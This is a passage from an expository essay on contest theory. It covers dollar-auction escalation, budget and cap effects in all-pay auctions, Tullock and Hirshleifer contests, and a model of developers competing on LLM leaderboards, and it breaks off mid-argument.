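Giving each bidder 5 cents more can cut the opening bid from 95 cents to 5 cents. The opening bid does not converge as budgets grow, so a large budget is a poor approximation of an unlimited one.

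O'Neill's solution also depends on what indifferent players do. If they always bid, they will raise their bids by as much as 20 nickels, the winning levels become 50, 30 and 10 nickels, and the opening bid falls to 50 cents. If they may either bid or pass, the rival might bid in situations where O'Neill assumes she will pass, and the solution is no longer unique.

O'Neill's strategy can also lose money when bidders care about each other's losses. Suppose Ann follows it and opens with 60 cents, but Beth mainly wants to hurt her and bids 65. Ann then follows the strategy and bids $1.55. Beth jumps to $2.50 and wins the dollar at a net loss of $1.50, while Ann loses $1.55.

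Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, studied a spiteful player bidding against a victim who doesn't suspect the rival's motives. When their budgets are equal, a strongly spiteful player can nearly always make the victim spend most of her budget and still win the prize. A player who cares only about the victim's loss can do more damage when his budget is smaller than hers than when it is larger, because she then believes she can win and may end up spending more than his whole budget.

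### Replies to O'Neill

O'Neill had looked at pure strategies, but in 1989 Wolfgang Leininger found mixed-strategy equilibria in which the bidding escalates, as Waniek and colleagues report. He also examined an auction with no minimum raise, where bidders can keep topping each other by smaller and smaller amounts, so the price levels off although the bidding continues.

Dekel and colleagues prove that in an auction with budgets and a minimum step, every equilibrium is in pure strategies if at least one budget is finite and no bidder's value is a whole number of steps. A bidder randomises only when exactly indifferent between raising and quitting. Consider the last point where a bidder might randomise. Play after that point is deterministic, and a raise is worth making only if the rival then quits. Because the bidder's value is not a whole number of steps, a raise that is certain to win earns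 either a profit or a loss, never exactly zero. The bidder therefore strictly prefers one option and has no reason to randomise.

Demange (1992), in *Rational Escalation*, dropped the assumption that the bidders know each other's strength. She proved that the only stable equilibrium (one robust to small disturbances) may then involve escalation, as the players learn through bidding which of them is stronger. This seems to me a more serious challenge to O'Neill than Leininger's.

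 Real rivals seldom know each other's resources to the nickel.

### In fixed steps, the larger budget wins

O'Neill's bidders had equal budgets and valued the prize equally. Dekel and colleagues let budgets and valuations differ, and acknowledge that Leininger had published most of their results in 1991. They start with the case where bids rise one step at a time. In that case, if at least one budget is finite, there is a single equilibrium, and the bidder with the larger budget wins regardless of how much each bidder values the prize.

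Suppose the prize is worth 102 cents to Ann, who has $1,000, and 62 cents to Beth, who has $1,001. Ann leaves at once and Beth gets the prize for nothing. If the bidding reached $1,000, Ann would have to stop. A few steps before that, Beth needs only a few more cents to win, so she will certainly stay, and Ann does better to quit. Knowing that Ann will quit there, Beth will also stay a few steps earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the first bid. If Ann had $1,002 instead, she would win for 5 cents.

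In a sealed first-price auction, a budget above the value of the prize makes no difference, because nobody would bid that much. In open bidding, only the cost of the next raise matters, so total spending could rise far above the value of the prize. The budgets then determine who would have to stop first, even though neither bidder comes close to her limit in equilibrium.

This result requires only one bidder to have a finite budget. If Ann has a million dollars and Beth has no limit, Beth wins. If neither has a limit, the whole range of equilibria is possible again.

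This prediction makes strong assumptions about the bidders. With budgets of about $1,000 and five-cent steps, the argument covers about 40,000 turns. Both women must know which budget is larger, even if the difference is only a few cents, and each must trust the other to follow the reasoning all the way back. If each believes she is richer, both will keep bidding.

### Large jumps favour the higher value

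Dekel and colleagues found that when bidders have no budgets and can raise by any number of steps, the bidder who values the prize more always wins, provided the values differ by at least one step. If Ann has the higher value, at 102 cents, she pays 5 cents and Beth leaves. If Beth had the higher value, Ann would leave at once and Beth would pay nothing.

This is because Ann will add up to 100 cents at a time and Beth only 60. If Ann leads by more than 60, Beth will quit, since catching up would cost her more than the prize is worth. If Ann leads by a little less, Beth could catch up, but Ann could then add 100 and restore a lead Beth would not try to close. Beth would have paid for nothing, so she quits at the smaller lead too. Repeating the argument shows that Ann needs only a smaller and smaller lead, down to a single step.

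Nobody makes a large jump in this equilibrium, but the possibility of one removes all the equilibria in which Beth wins. A small chance that a bidder never gives up, which Levin added to the second-price auction, has a similar effect here. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches an immediate win for the bidder with the higher value. If both bidders are willing to add the same maximum amount, however, there are several equilibria again, even when jumps are allowed.

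When there are budgets as well, each bidder's strength is usually the smaller of two amounts: her budget and the most she is willing to add at once. These are the winners when the prize is worth 102 cents to Ann and 62 to Beth:

| Budgets | Fixed steps | Jumps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either may win | Ann |
| Ann $10, Beth $20 | Beth | Ann |
| Ann 50 cents, Beth $20 | Beth | Beth |

In the middle row, Beth's larger budget does not help her if Ann can make jump bids, because Ann can open with a bid that Beth could afford to match but would not want to.

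One exception favours the first bidder. Dekel and colleagues give an example with bids in whole dollars, where Ann values the prize at $10.50 and has a budget of $20, while Beth values it at $13.50 and has a budget of $15. Ann moves first. If she bids $6, Beth will go no higher than $13, and Ann can then add $10 to reach $16, which is more than Beth has. Beth therefore stays out. If Beth moved first, she could jump to $11 and win.

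Ann can do this with a smaller opening bid. Dekel and colleagues put it at $3, but their rules require Ann to exceed Beth's bid, so she needs $4. After an opening of $3, Beth could jump to $13, and Ann, who will add at most $10, could only tie. The opening bid that Ann needs rises with Beth's budget, assuming that Ann's own budget is always larger:

| Beth's budget | Winner | Ann's opening bid |
|---|---|---|
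| $15 | Ann | $4 |
| $30 | Ann | $7 |
| $49 | Ann | $10 |
| $50 or more | Beth | None |

In a race of maximum raises, Beth gains $3 on Ann in each round. With $50, she can continue until Ann would have to add more than $10 to overtake her, but with $49 she runs out of money just before that. A budget nearly four times what the prize is worth to Beth can therefore decide the auction, even with jumps.

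Who wins also depends on the rule for ties. In O'Neill's auction, Beth must outbid Ann to stay in, and Ann wins when their budgets and values are equal. Dekel and colleagues let Beth stay in by matching Ann's bid. With equal budgets and values, she can match every bid up to the limit, so Ann doesn't open and Beth wins without paying.

### Jumps as signals

If the bidders know only their own values, a large opening bid also conveys information. Dekel and colleagues describe an equilibrium without budgets in which Ann opens with the amount she would bid in a sealed first-price all-pay auction. If values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, she bids 60²/200 = 18 when her value is 60. Beth can infer Ann's value from this bid. She leaves if her own value is lower and jumps to 60 if it is higher, after which Ann leaves.

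The bidder with the higher value always wins, and the auction ends within two bids. Total payments average 33, the average of the lower of the two values. Bidding escalates much less than in Demange's model, but Dekel and colleagues see no reason to think their equilibrium is the only one. They are also unsure whether jumps still guarantee that the bidder with the higher value wins when both players bid at the same time in each round, even if the values are known.

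An opening jump can deter a rival more directly when the highest bidder is not certain to win. *Time Is Money* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to blockchains, where a user who spots a profitable trade must announce it publicly and an attacker can then pay to have a copy processed first. The paper proposes choosing which transaction is processed first by a lottery in which each bid's weight is the bid raised to some power.

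Suppose losers pay in full, each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to the square of their bid, and the prize is 100. If the user opens with 50, an attacker who also bids 50 wins half the time and breaks even on average. Any other positive bid loses money on average. For example, a bid of 30 wins about 26% of the time and a bid of 80 about 72%. The user has to bid and pay the full 50, whereas Ann in the dollar auction without budgets wins for 5 cents because Beth knows what Ann could bid next.

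## Caps on sealed bids

A budget far above the value of the prize can decide who wins a dollar auction, but in a sealed first-price all-pay auction, a cap matters only if it is below that value. When it does matter, it changes the form of the equilibrium and can raise or reduce total spending.

### Two bidders under a cap

Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), studied two lobbyists competing for a prize such as a government contract. The politician cannot openly sell it, so it goes to whoever contributes more. Ties are settled by a coin toss, and neither lobbyist may contribute more than m. If the prize is worth v₁ to the stronger bidder and v₂ to the weaker, there are three cases:

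- If m is below v₂/2, both bid exactly m.
- If m is between v₂/2 and v₂, both mix low bids with a lump of probability at m.
- If m is above v₂, the cap has no effect.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Beth, the cap is 1.9, and ties are broken evenly. If both bid 1.9, Ann's expected payoff is 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 and Beth's is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. Neither can gain by changing her bid, because a lower bid would lose and the cap forbids a higher one. The auction therefore has an equilibrium in which neither bidder randomizes, which it lacks without a cap.

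There is no other equilibrium. Each woman can guarantee herself at least a tie by bidding the cap, so in any equilibrium Beth must earn at least 0.1 and Ann at least 3.1. This rules out a mixed equilibrium, in which bids would start from zero and at least one bidder would earn nothing.

With a cap of 3, Beth would lose 1 on average by always matching Ann, so they randomise. Their low bids run from 0 to 2m − v₂ = 2:

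| | Bids 0 | Between 0 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Exactly 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Beth | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If Ann bids 3, she wins 90% of the time, counting half the ties as wins, and earns 9 − 3 = 6 on average. A bid just above zero wins 60% of the time and also earns her 6. If Beth bids 3, she wins 75% of the time and earns 3 − 3 = 0 on average, the same as staying out. A bid of 2.5 would win no more often than a bid of 2.

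### How a cap can raise spending

These are the averages for different caps:

| Cap | Ann spends | Beth spends | Total | Ann wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Any cap between 1.4 and 2 raises total spending. Without a cap, Ann can bid more than Beth is willing to pay, and Beth stays out 60% of the time. A cap of 1.9 removes that advantage, so Beth always competes. Ann spends slightly less than she did without the cap, but Beth's spending more than doubles.

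At a cap of exactly 2, Beth is indifferent between matching Ann and staying out. An equilibrium exists for every probability of Beth matching from 40% to 100%, and average total spending can be anything from 2.8 to 4.

The cap of 1.9 also gives the prize to Beth more often, which reduces its average value to the winner from 8.8 to 7. Che and Gale note that this could still benefit society if Beth represents a diffuse group, such as consumers, whose members leave the lobbying to one another and so bid less than the prize is worth to them collectively.

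If both bidders value the prize at v, a cap can't raise their total spending. Together they spend v on average without a cap. If the cap m is below v/2, each bids m, so they spend 2m, which is less than v.

A cap can also draw in bidders who would otherwise stay out. Suppose Carol values the prize at 3.9. Without a cap, only Ann and Beth bid, and they spend a total of 2.8 on average. With a cap of 1.25, there is an equilibrium in which all three bid the cap, because a one-in-three chance of the prize is worth 1.3 to Carol. Total spending rises to 3.75. Without Carol, the same cap would cut it to 2.5.

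Spending on US congressional races doubled after a law limited campaign contributions. Che and Gale do not treat this as proof of their theory, because other things changed over the same period and donors had indirect ways to contribute.

Later work suggests that the increase in total bids depends on having a few unequal bidders and a regulator who knows their values. In *Bid Caps in Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) proved that in a large enough contest, a cap that affects bidding always lowers total bids if each extra unit of bid costs no more than the last. In a small contest, Ann and Beth face different competition because each faces the other's strategy, so a slight change in the cap can abruptly bring one of them into the contest. In a large contest, everyone faces almost the same competition, so small changes in the cap have small effects. If each extra unit costs more than the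 last, however, a cap can raise total bids even in a large contest.

*The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* considers a government that doesn't know how much the prize is worth to each lobbyist. A lower cap may increase spending in a particular contest, but it always reduces the government's expected spending by lobbyists. According to *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), once a cap is low enough to affect bidding, tightening it also reduces average contributions if the politician favours one lobbyist's position.

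### Caps that bidders can exceed

Contestants can exceed many real caps by paying a penalty. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (2006), mention an Israeli party fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance rules, and American baseball and basketball teams that pay a luxury tax when their salaries exceed a cap. Contestants can also spend on something the cap does not cover. College sports rules restrict how universities recruit players, but the University of Oregon could still spend $3 million on a football locker room.

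Kaplan and Wettstein assume that a bid of x costs either bidder c(x), including any penalty, and that c rises continuously. The equilibrium is then

F₁(x) = c(x)/v₂ and F₂(x) = (v₁ − v₂ + c(x))/v₁.

These are the usual first-price formulas with the bid replaced by its cost. In effect, each bidder chooses how much to spend, and whoever spends more wins. A penalty changes how high a bidder can bid for a given amount of spending, but not the average spending or either bidder's chance of winning.

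Suppose Ann values the prize at 10 and Beth values it at 4, and each pays a fine of 1 for every unit she bids above 1.9. Their average total outlay is still 2.8, of which about 2.4 is bids and 0.4 is fines. Even if the fine rises almost vertically at 1.9, the outlay stays at 2.8, with bids of about 2.0 and fines of 0.8. An absolute cap of 1.9 produces total bids of 3.8. Unlike the cap, a fine lets Ann outbid Beth by a tiny amount if she is willing to pay it, which keeps Beth from bidding most of the time.

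In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*, Che and Gale (2006) accept this result but show that it depends on the bidders having the same costs. Suppose Ann and Beth both value the prize at $10, but raising a dollar takes effort worth 50 cents for Ann and a full dollar for Beth. Without a cap, their total costs average $5. Now add a cap of $4 and a non-monetary penalty, such as a risk of prison, equivalent to $1 for each dollar bid above the cap. Because the penalty is the same for both, Ann's fund-raising advantage matters less. Beth wins 35.5% of the time instead of 25%, and average total costs rise to $6.50.

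This result concerns total costs, including penalties, and does not mean that the politician receives more. In the example, average contributions fall from 7.50 to about 6.98. A fine that the bidders must raise the same way as their contributions would leave total costs at 5.

In Che and Gale's other example, bidders compete with both money and effort. If Ann is better at raising money, she relies on it more than Beth does, so a cap on money may restrict only Ann, which again narrows her advantage and raises total costs. Olszewski and Siegel found that in large contests, caps with a penalty for exceeding them always reduce total bids, even if bidders' costs differ.

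### Who wins a tie at the cap

Tie-breaking rules, which make no difference in the usual first-price auction, matter under a cap because bidders often tie there. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, let the rule favour either bidder, as in weightlifting, where the lighter athlete wins a tie. With values of 10 and 4, Szech's formulas give these results:

| Cap | Who wins a tie | Average total spending |
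|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Coin toss | 3.8 |
| 1.9 | Ann | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | Beth | 2.2 |
| Just below 4 | Beth | 5.2 |
| 2.86 | Beth, five times in seven | 5.7 |

If Ann wins every tie, any cap below 4 reduces total spending, as most people would expect. Ann bids the cap when she would otherwise have bid above it, and Beth stays out when she would otherwise have done so.

If Beth wins every tie, only she can guarantee a win by bidding the cap. With a cap just below 4, she bids it about 60% of the time, roughly as often as she would stay out without a cap. Average spending reaches its highest possible level in the last row, where both women bid the cap and expect to earn zero.

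In Szech's model, the capped auction has an equilibrium under any tie rule. Without a cap, the tie rule can affect whether an equilibrium exists, but only when the prize is worth nothing to Beth. She then bids zero. If Ann wins ties, she also bids zero. If Ann might lose a tie, she wants to bid slightly more than zero, but there is no smallest positive bid, so there is no equilibrium.

Unequal budgets that both bidders know about work much like a tie rule. If Ann can't bid more than 1.9 but Beth can, Beth can always bid just above 1.9, which is as good as winning every tie there. In equilibrium, Beth's average profit is about 2.1 and Ann's is zero, even though the prize is worth two and a half times as much to Ann as to Beth.

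### The second-price auction under a cap

In the second-price auction without a cap, bids in the symmetric equilibrium can be any size. With a cap of m, if two bidders who both value the prize at v tie at m, each pays m and has an even chance of winning, so each expects a payoff of v/2 − m. When m is below v/2, this payoff is positive and both bid m.

Suppose m is at least v/2, and think of a bid again as a plan to stay in up to that level.

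1. Suppose Ann is still in at x and knows that Beth will stay until the cap. Leaving gives Ann −x, and staying to the cap gives her v/2 − m on average. The two are equal at x = m − v/2.
2. Above that level, staying to the cap is better than leaving, so neither woman leaves.
3. Below it, each must leave at a rate of 1/v to keep the other indifferent, as in the auction without a cap.

The equilibrium is therefore

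F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/v) for x from 0 to m − v/2,

with the remaining probability, exp(−(m − v/2)/v), in a lump at m.

Every bid up to m − v/2 earns zero on average, as it does without a cap. A bid of m also earns zero, because a bidder who has reached m − v/2 does equally well by stopping there or continuing to the cap. A bid between these levels is worse, since it costs more than a bid of m − v/2 but wins no more often. This equilibrium is a special case of a general result for contests with a fixed end in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*.

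For a prize of 100:

| Cap | Bidders may leave up to | Chance that a bidder bids the cap | Chance that both do | Total if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 61% | 37% | 200 |
| 150 | 100 | 37% | 14% | 300 |
| 250 | 200 | 14% | 2% | 500 |

Average total spending is 100 in every row, because both bidders expect to earn zero and one of them always gets the prize. The cap rules out the most expensive auctions but makes some fairly expensive ones more common. With a cap of 100, total spending reaches 200 in 37% of auctions, compared with 14% when there is no cap.

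Vartiainen found that a cap lowers revenue in the second-price auction, but modelled the cap as a very steep rise in costs. With such a cap at 100, revenue from bids would average about 86, and the bidders would also bear penalties not counted in that revenue.

When the cap m is above v/2, there are still equilibria in which one bidder stays out and the other bids the cap. There is also a range of equilibria in which one bidder sometimes leaves at the start. A cap below v/2 removes all of these equilibria.

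If the values differ, a cap removes the equilibria in which both bidders randomise over when to leave. Suppose Ann values the prize at 100, Beth values it at 60, and the cap is 150. Ann prefers going on to the cap over leaving once spending passes 150 − 50 = 100, and Beth does once it passes 150 − 30 = 120, so they can't both be indifferent at the same level. With sealed bids, it is still an equilibrium for either woman to stay out while the other bids 150.

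If Ann and Beth can each see whether the other is still in, the only subgame perfect outcome is for Beth to leave immediately. Between 100 and 120, Ann will not leave, so Beth should. Just before 100, Ann therefore expects Beth to leave soon and stays in, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier point back to the start. The cap favours the bidder with the higher value, even though neither bidder comes near it.

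### Private budgets

Bidders often don't know how much their rivals can afford. In *On the Continuous Equilibria of Affiliated-Value, All-Pay Auctions with Private Budget Constraints*, Kotowski and Li (2013) studied sealed auctions in which each bidder has a private budget and private information about the prize's value. They looked for equilibria in which bids rise smoothly with that information until a bidder reaches her budget.

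Such an equilibrium may not exist if too many budgets are close together. If many rivals can't afford to bid more than about 10, raising a bid from just below 10 to just above it beats all of them. Bidders with more money would then bid above 10 rather than just below it, so their bids could not rise smoothly through 10.

Whether a smooth equilibrium exists also depends on the number of bidders. In one of Kotowski and Li's examples, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while budgets start at 0.1 and average 0.35. With two bidders, a bidder who goes slightly above 0.1 adds about 0.99 cents to her expected winnings for each extra cent she bids, by beating a rival who values the prize more but can't afford to compete. This gain is less than the extra cent costs her, and a smooth equilibrium exists. With three bidders, the gain is about 1.06 cents, so she would keep raising her bid, and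 there is no smooth equilibrium. With ten, the gain at 0.1 is only 0.98 cents, but it exceeds a cent at higher bids, so again there is no smooth equilibrium.

The auction may still have an equilibrium despite these failures, and Kotowski and Li also discuss equilibria in which bids jump. When a smooth equilibrium exists, budget limits can lead bidders with plenty of money and middling values to bid more than they would if nobody had a budget, because a higher bid now also beats rivals who cannot afford to match it. In the second-price auction, everyone who can afford to bid more does so.

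*Resource inequality in the war of attrition* examines open contests in which the players take turns and keep their budgets private. With a further restriction on what players may infer from unexpected moves, there is only one equilibrium, in which richer players always fight and poorer ones may imitate them until their money runs out. If both budgets were infinite, there would again be several equilibria.

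### Three jobs a cap can do

A cap can create an equilibrium where none existed, lead bidders to choose definite bids instead of random ones, or reduce spending, and it may do one of these without the others.

A lawsuit under the British rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, has no equilibrium with finite payoffs if spending is unlimited. A cap on spending creates one, but it can leave both sides with large losses. Suppose the disputed asset is worth 100 to each side and the court caps spending at m. If both spend m, each expects 50 − m. A litigant who spent less would certainly lose and would have to pay at least her opponent's m, so both spend the maximum, however high it is. With a cap of 10,000, each expects to lose 9,950.

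The next table compares this case with several others, using a coin toss for ties unless the table says otherwise.

| Contest and cap | Creates an equilibrium? | Makes random bids definite? | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| British rule, value 100, cap 10,000 | Yes | No equilibrium to change | 20,000 |
| First-price, both values 100, cap 40 | No, one existed | Yes | Falls from 100 to 80 |
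| First-price, values 10 and 4, cap 1.9 | No, one existed | Yes | Rises from 2.8 to 3.8 |
| First-price, values 10 and 4, cap 3 | No, one existed | No | Stays at 2.8 |
| First-price, values 10 and 4, cap 1.9, Ann wins ties | No, one existed | No | Falls from 2.8 to 1.6 |
| Second-price, both values 100, cap 150, symmetric equilibrium | No, one existed | No | Stays at 100 |

When two bidders both bid the cap m, they spend 2m in total. Such a cap reduces average total spending only if it is less than half the average total without a cap. For values of 10 and 4, the cap must be below 1.4, even though Ann alone spends 2 on average without one.

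## Noise and diminishing returns

Luck, like a cap, can lead players to choose definite amounts. In a first-price all-pay auction, a tiny extra bid can turn a certain loss into a certain win. If luck also affects who wins, a tiny extra bid improves the odds only slightly. Whether players then settle on definite amounts depends on how much luck there is and how fast the returns to spending diminish.

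### The Tullock contest

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed what became the standard model of such contests. A player who spends xᵢ wins with probability

xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + … + xₙ^r),

where r measures how decisive spending is. At r = 0 only luck matters, and r = 1 gives the lottery contest. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches the first-price all-pay auction. If Ann spends 60 and Beth 40, Ann wins 60% of the time at r = 1, 77% at r = 3 and 98% at r = 10.

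Let p be Ann's chance of winning. A small increase in her spending raises p at a rate of rp(1 − p)/x. At her best positive level of spending, the gain from an extra unit, vrp(1 − p)/x, equals its cost of 1, so

x = rp(1 − p)v.

If n identical players all spend the same amount, then p = 1/n and each spends

x = r(n − 1)v/n².

This ensures only that small changes do not help. When r is at most 1, each extra unit adds less to a player's chances than the last, so large changes don't help either. When r is above 1, the first few units hardly improve a player's chances, and her payoff falls before it rises to a peak. She must therefore compare the peak with spending nothing. Her payoff at the peak is pv − x = pv[1 − r(1 − p)], which is at least zero only if

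p ≥ 1 − 1/r.

With p = 1/n, this means that r can be at most n/(n − 1). For a prize of 100:

| Players | Each spends at r = 1 | Total at r = 1 | Highest r for a symmetric pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1.11 |

At the highest r in each row, total spending reaches 100 and the players' expected profit is zero. With more players, a pure equilibrium requires more noise.

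The odds of winning still jump at one point, where nobody spends anything. Any player could then win for certain by spending any positive amount, however small, so zero spending by everyone is never an equilibrium. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that this jump is unavoidable when the odds don't depend on the unit of currency. Spending of 2 and 1 gives the same odds as 0.02 and 0.01, so the odds don't approach an even split as both amounts shrink in proportion. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) mentions one fix, which is to add a small constant to the denominator of the win probability, so that sometimes nobody wins.

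When returns diminish, an equilibrium exists despite the jump. Corchón proves that identical players then have exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium. The same holds if part of the prize grows with everyone's efforts, provided that beyond some level an extra unit of effort costs more than it adds to the prize. If the prize is fixed, this remains the only equilibrium even when players may randomise.

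When r is above 1, three or more players can have several pure equilibria. At r = 1.4, with a prize of 100, three players can each spend 31.1 and earn 2.2. In another equilibrium, two of them each spend 35 and earn 15, while the third stays out because spending any positive amount would lose money on average. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) identifies a class of contests, including a modified Tullock contest, in which a pure equilibrium is the only equilibrium if any deviation from it strictly hurts the player who deviates. In that case, even a mediator who recommended spending levels could not help the players collude on lower ones.

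*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses the condition on p to show that no pure equilibrium exists when r is above 2. Every active player would need more than half the chance of winning, so only one could be active. That player would keep cutting her spending towards zero, since any positive amount wins.

### When spending is too decisive

At r = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 each for two players competing for a prize of 100. Each would lose 25 on average and could avoid the loss by spending nothing. Tullock and others mistakenly took such figures as evidence that contestants might collectively spend more than a prize was worth. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that the two-player contest has a symmetric mixed equilibrium, and that no equilibrium has average total spending above the value of the prize.

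They first let players spend only whole units, then made the units smaller. In the limit, average total spending equals v. The correction also changes how to interpret an experiment by Millner and Pratt, who offered subjects a prize of $8. At r = 3, the faulty formula predicts spending of $6 each. Subjects spent $3.34 on average, which is much closer to the $4 average in the mixed equilibrium with continuous spending.

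The equilibrium looks unlike that of the all-pay auction, where bids spread over a continuous range. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, proved that in any symmetric equilibrium with r above 2, players choose from an infinite list of separate amounts that get closer and closer to zero. The two largest amounts carry most of the probability when r is only a little above 2. Scaling Ewerhart's numerical solutions to a prize of 100 gives:

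| r | Largest amount | Second largest | Chance that the total exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 55.6 (89% of the time) | 7.2 (9%) | 79% |
| 3 | 60.1 (79%) | 14.4 (14%) | 63% |
| 10 | 83.9 (31%) | 61.8 (16%) | 47% |

Average total spending is 100 in each row. Just above r = 2, both players almost always spend slightly more than 50, so the total nearly always exceeds the value of the prize.

Players avoid the amounts in between because of what Ewerhart calls a cost of being "halfhearted". At r = 3, spending 35 loses about 2 on average, because it is too little to do well against a rival who spends 60 and more than necessary against one who spends 14.

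### Dividing the prize

The limits on r assume that one winner takes the whole prize. *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests* shows that when a winner-take-all contest has no symmetric pure equilibrium, giving part of the prize to other players can restore one, because each player then gains less by spending more.

The rule also matters when players compete on several fronts. Suppose Ann and Beth fight seven simultaneous battles, each with r = 1, for a total prize of 100. If each battle carries a seventh of the prize, each is a separate lottery contest with its own pure equilibrium. If the prize goes to whoever wins most battles, a battle matters only when the other six split evenly, which happens 31% of the time between equal players. Each battle is then worth about 31, and by the formula each woman spends 7.8 on it. Her total over seven battles is 54.7, but her expected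 prize is only 50, so she would do better to spend nothing. With five battles the total is 46.9, which is less than her expected prize.

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) credits Klumpp and Polborn with the general argument that, under majority rule, no pure equilibrium exists once there are enough battles. With proportional prizes and r at most 1, a pure equilibrium exists for any number of battles, even if one player has higher costs.

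### Contests decided by differences

In a Tullock contest, only the ratio of spending matters, so a lead of 2 to 1 is worth as much as one of 200 to 100. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed letting the difference decide. If Ann spends x and Beth spends y, Ann wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−k(x − y))).

This is the logistic curve, and a larger k makes it steeper. A player who spends nothing still has some chance of winning, and an extra unit of spending raises a player's chance most when both sides spend the same amount.

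When both players spend the same amount, spending one more unit raises a player's chance of winning by about k/4. If v is the value a player places on the prize and kv is at most 4 for both players, the extra unit is never worth its cost, so both spend nothing. If one player values the prize much more than the other, there is another pure equilibrium in which only that player spends. For example, with k = 0.04 and values of 400 and 100, the stronger player spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time, while the weaker player spends nothing. If the two values are nearly equal and above 4/k, there is no pure equilibrium.

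Hirshleifer noted that his contest has a mixed-strategy equilibrium even when it has no pure one, because the payoffs are continuous. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) proved that this mixed equilibrium is unique and that each side chooses from a finite number of spending levels. In any pure equilibrium, at most one side spends anything. As the noise disappears, the players' payoffs approach those of the first-price all-pay auction. Ewerhart and Sun (2024) found a similar pattern with more players in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*. At most one player spends anything in equilibrium when noise is high or intermediate, while some players randomise when there is little noise.

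Noise can restore a pure equilibrium by making competition pointless. Hirshleifer observed that both sides might each spend a definite positive amount if each extra unit cost more than the last. Diminishing returns have the same effect, since each extra point of performance then costs more than the one before.

### Competing on leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank language models by head-to-head comparisons. On LM Arena, for example, people compare two models' answers, and the site computes ratings from the results. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen model developers who invest in several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win these comparisons. A production function turns a developer's investment into performance, and a win function σ turns the difference in two models' performance into a chance of winning.

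With two developers and one capability, a developer who invests x against a rival who invests y gets

σ(f(x) − f(y)) − c(x),

where f is the production function and c the cost. With more rivals and capabilities, the first term becomes an average win rate, with weights for the importance of each capability. The logistic σ corresponds to the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results.

The model sets no maximum investment, but it limits the prize to a win rate of at most 1. Any investment that costs more than 1 is therefore worse than investing nothing, whatever the rivals do. The truncation argument then applies, and the remaining investments form a compact set. The argument would fail if the value of a win could grow as fast as the cost of investment.

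To guarantee a pure equilibrium, Raman and colleagues also require that costs rise at least proportionally with investment and that returns diminish fast enough. With one capability, the condition is

−f″(x)/f′(x)² ≥ the largest value of σ″(z)/σ′(z).

The left side measures how quickly returns diminish, and the right side measures how strongly the win function can curve upwards. A developer who is behind is on the upward-curving part, where each extra point of performance raises its win rate by more than the last until it draws level, which encourages large jumps. If extra points become expensive quickly enough, the curve of win rate against investment bends downwards throughout, and Debreu's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium.

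Suppose that σ is logistic with steepness τ and that f(x) = a ln(1 + x), so that doubling 1 + x always adds the same amount of performance. The right side of the condition is then τ and the left side is 1/a, so the condition becomes aτ ≤ 1. The chance of winning is

(1 + x)^(aτ) / [(1 + x)^(aτ) + (1 + y)^(aτ)].

This is a Tullock contest with r = aτ in which both developers start with one free unit of investment. The familiar condition r ≤ 1 is sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary, because two identical developers with proportional costs have one up to aτ = 2. If aτ = 1 and each unit costs 0.05, each developer invests 4 units, pays 0.2 and wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.3.

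Developers with different strengths may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, two capabilities count equally, each developer is four times as productive in one of them, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its stronger capability and nothing in the other. It wins two-thirds of comparisons in its stronger capability and a third in its weaker one. Identical developers who meet the condition have an equilibrium in which they all make the same investments.

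Raman and colleagues compared the model's broader predictions with LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved more where they were further behind, with an extra 10 points of deficit associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next major release. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Diminishing returns could produce this pattern, but so could other causes, such as competitors copying one another. These data also don't show whether returns diminish fast enough to satisfy the condition for a pure equilibrium.

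Another assumption that favours a pure equilibrium is that developers care about their weighted win rate, which works like the proportional prizes above. If most of the reward went to the top-ranked model, a small improvement could bring a large gain, and the theorem would no longer apply. The paper acknowledges that using win rate instead of rank affects whether an equilibrium exists.

### A leaderboard without a pure equilibrium

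To show what happens without diminishing returns, Raman and colleagues take two developers with f(x) = x, a cost of α per unit and a logistic win function of steepness τ. They prove that no pure equilibrium exists when τ is greater than 4α. With τ = 1 and α = 0.2, the argument goes as follows:

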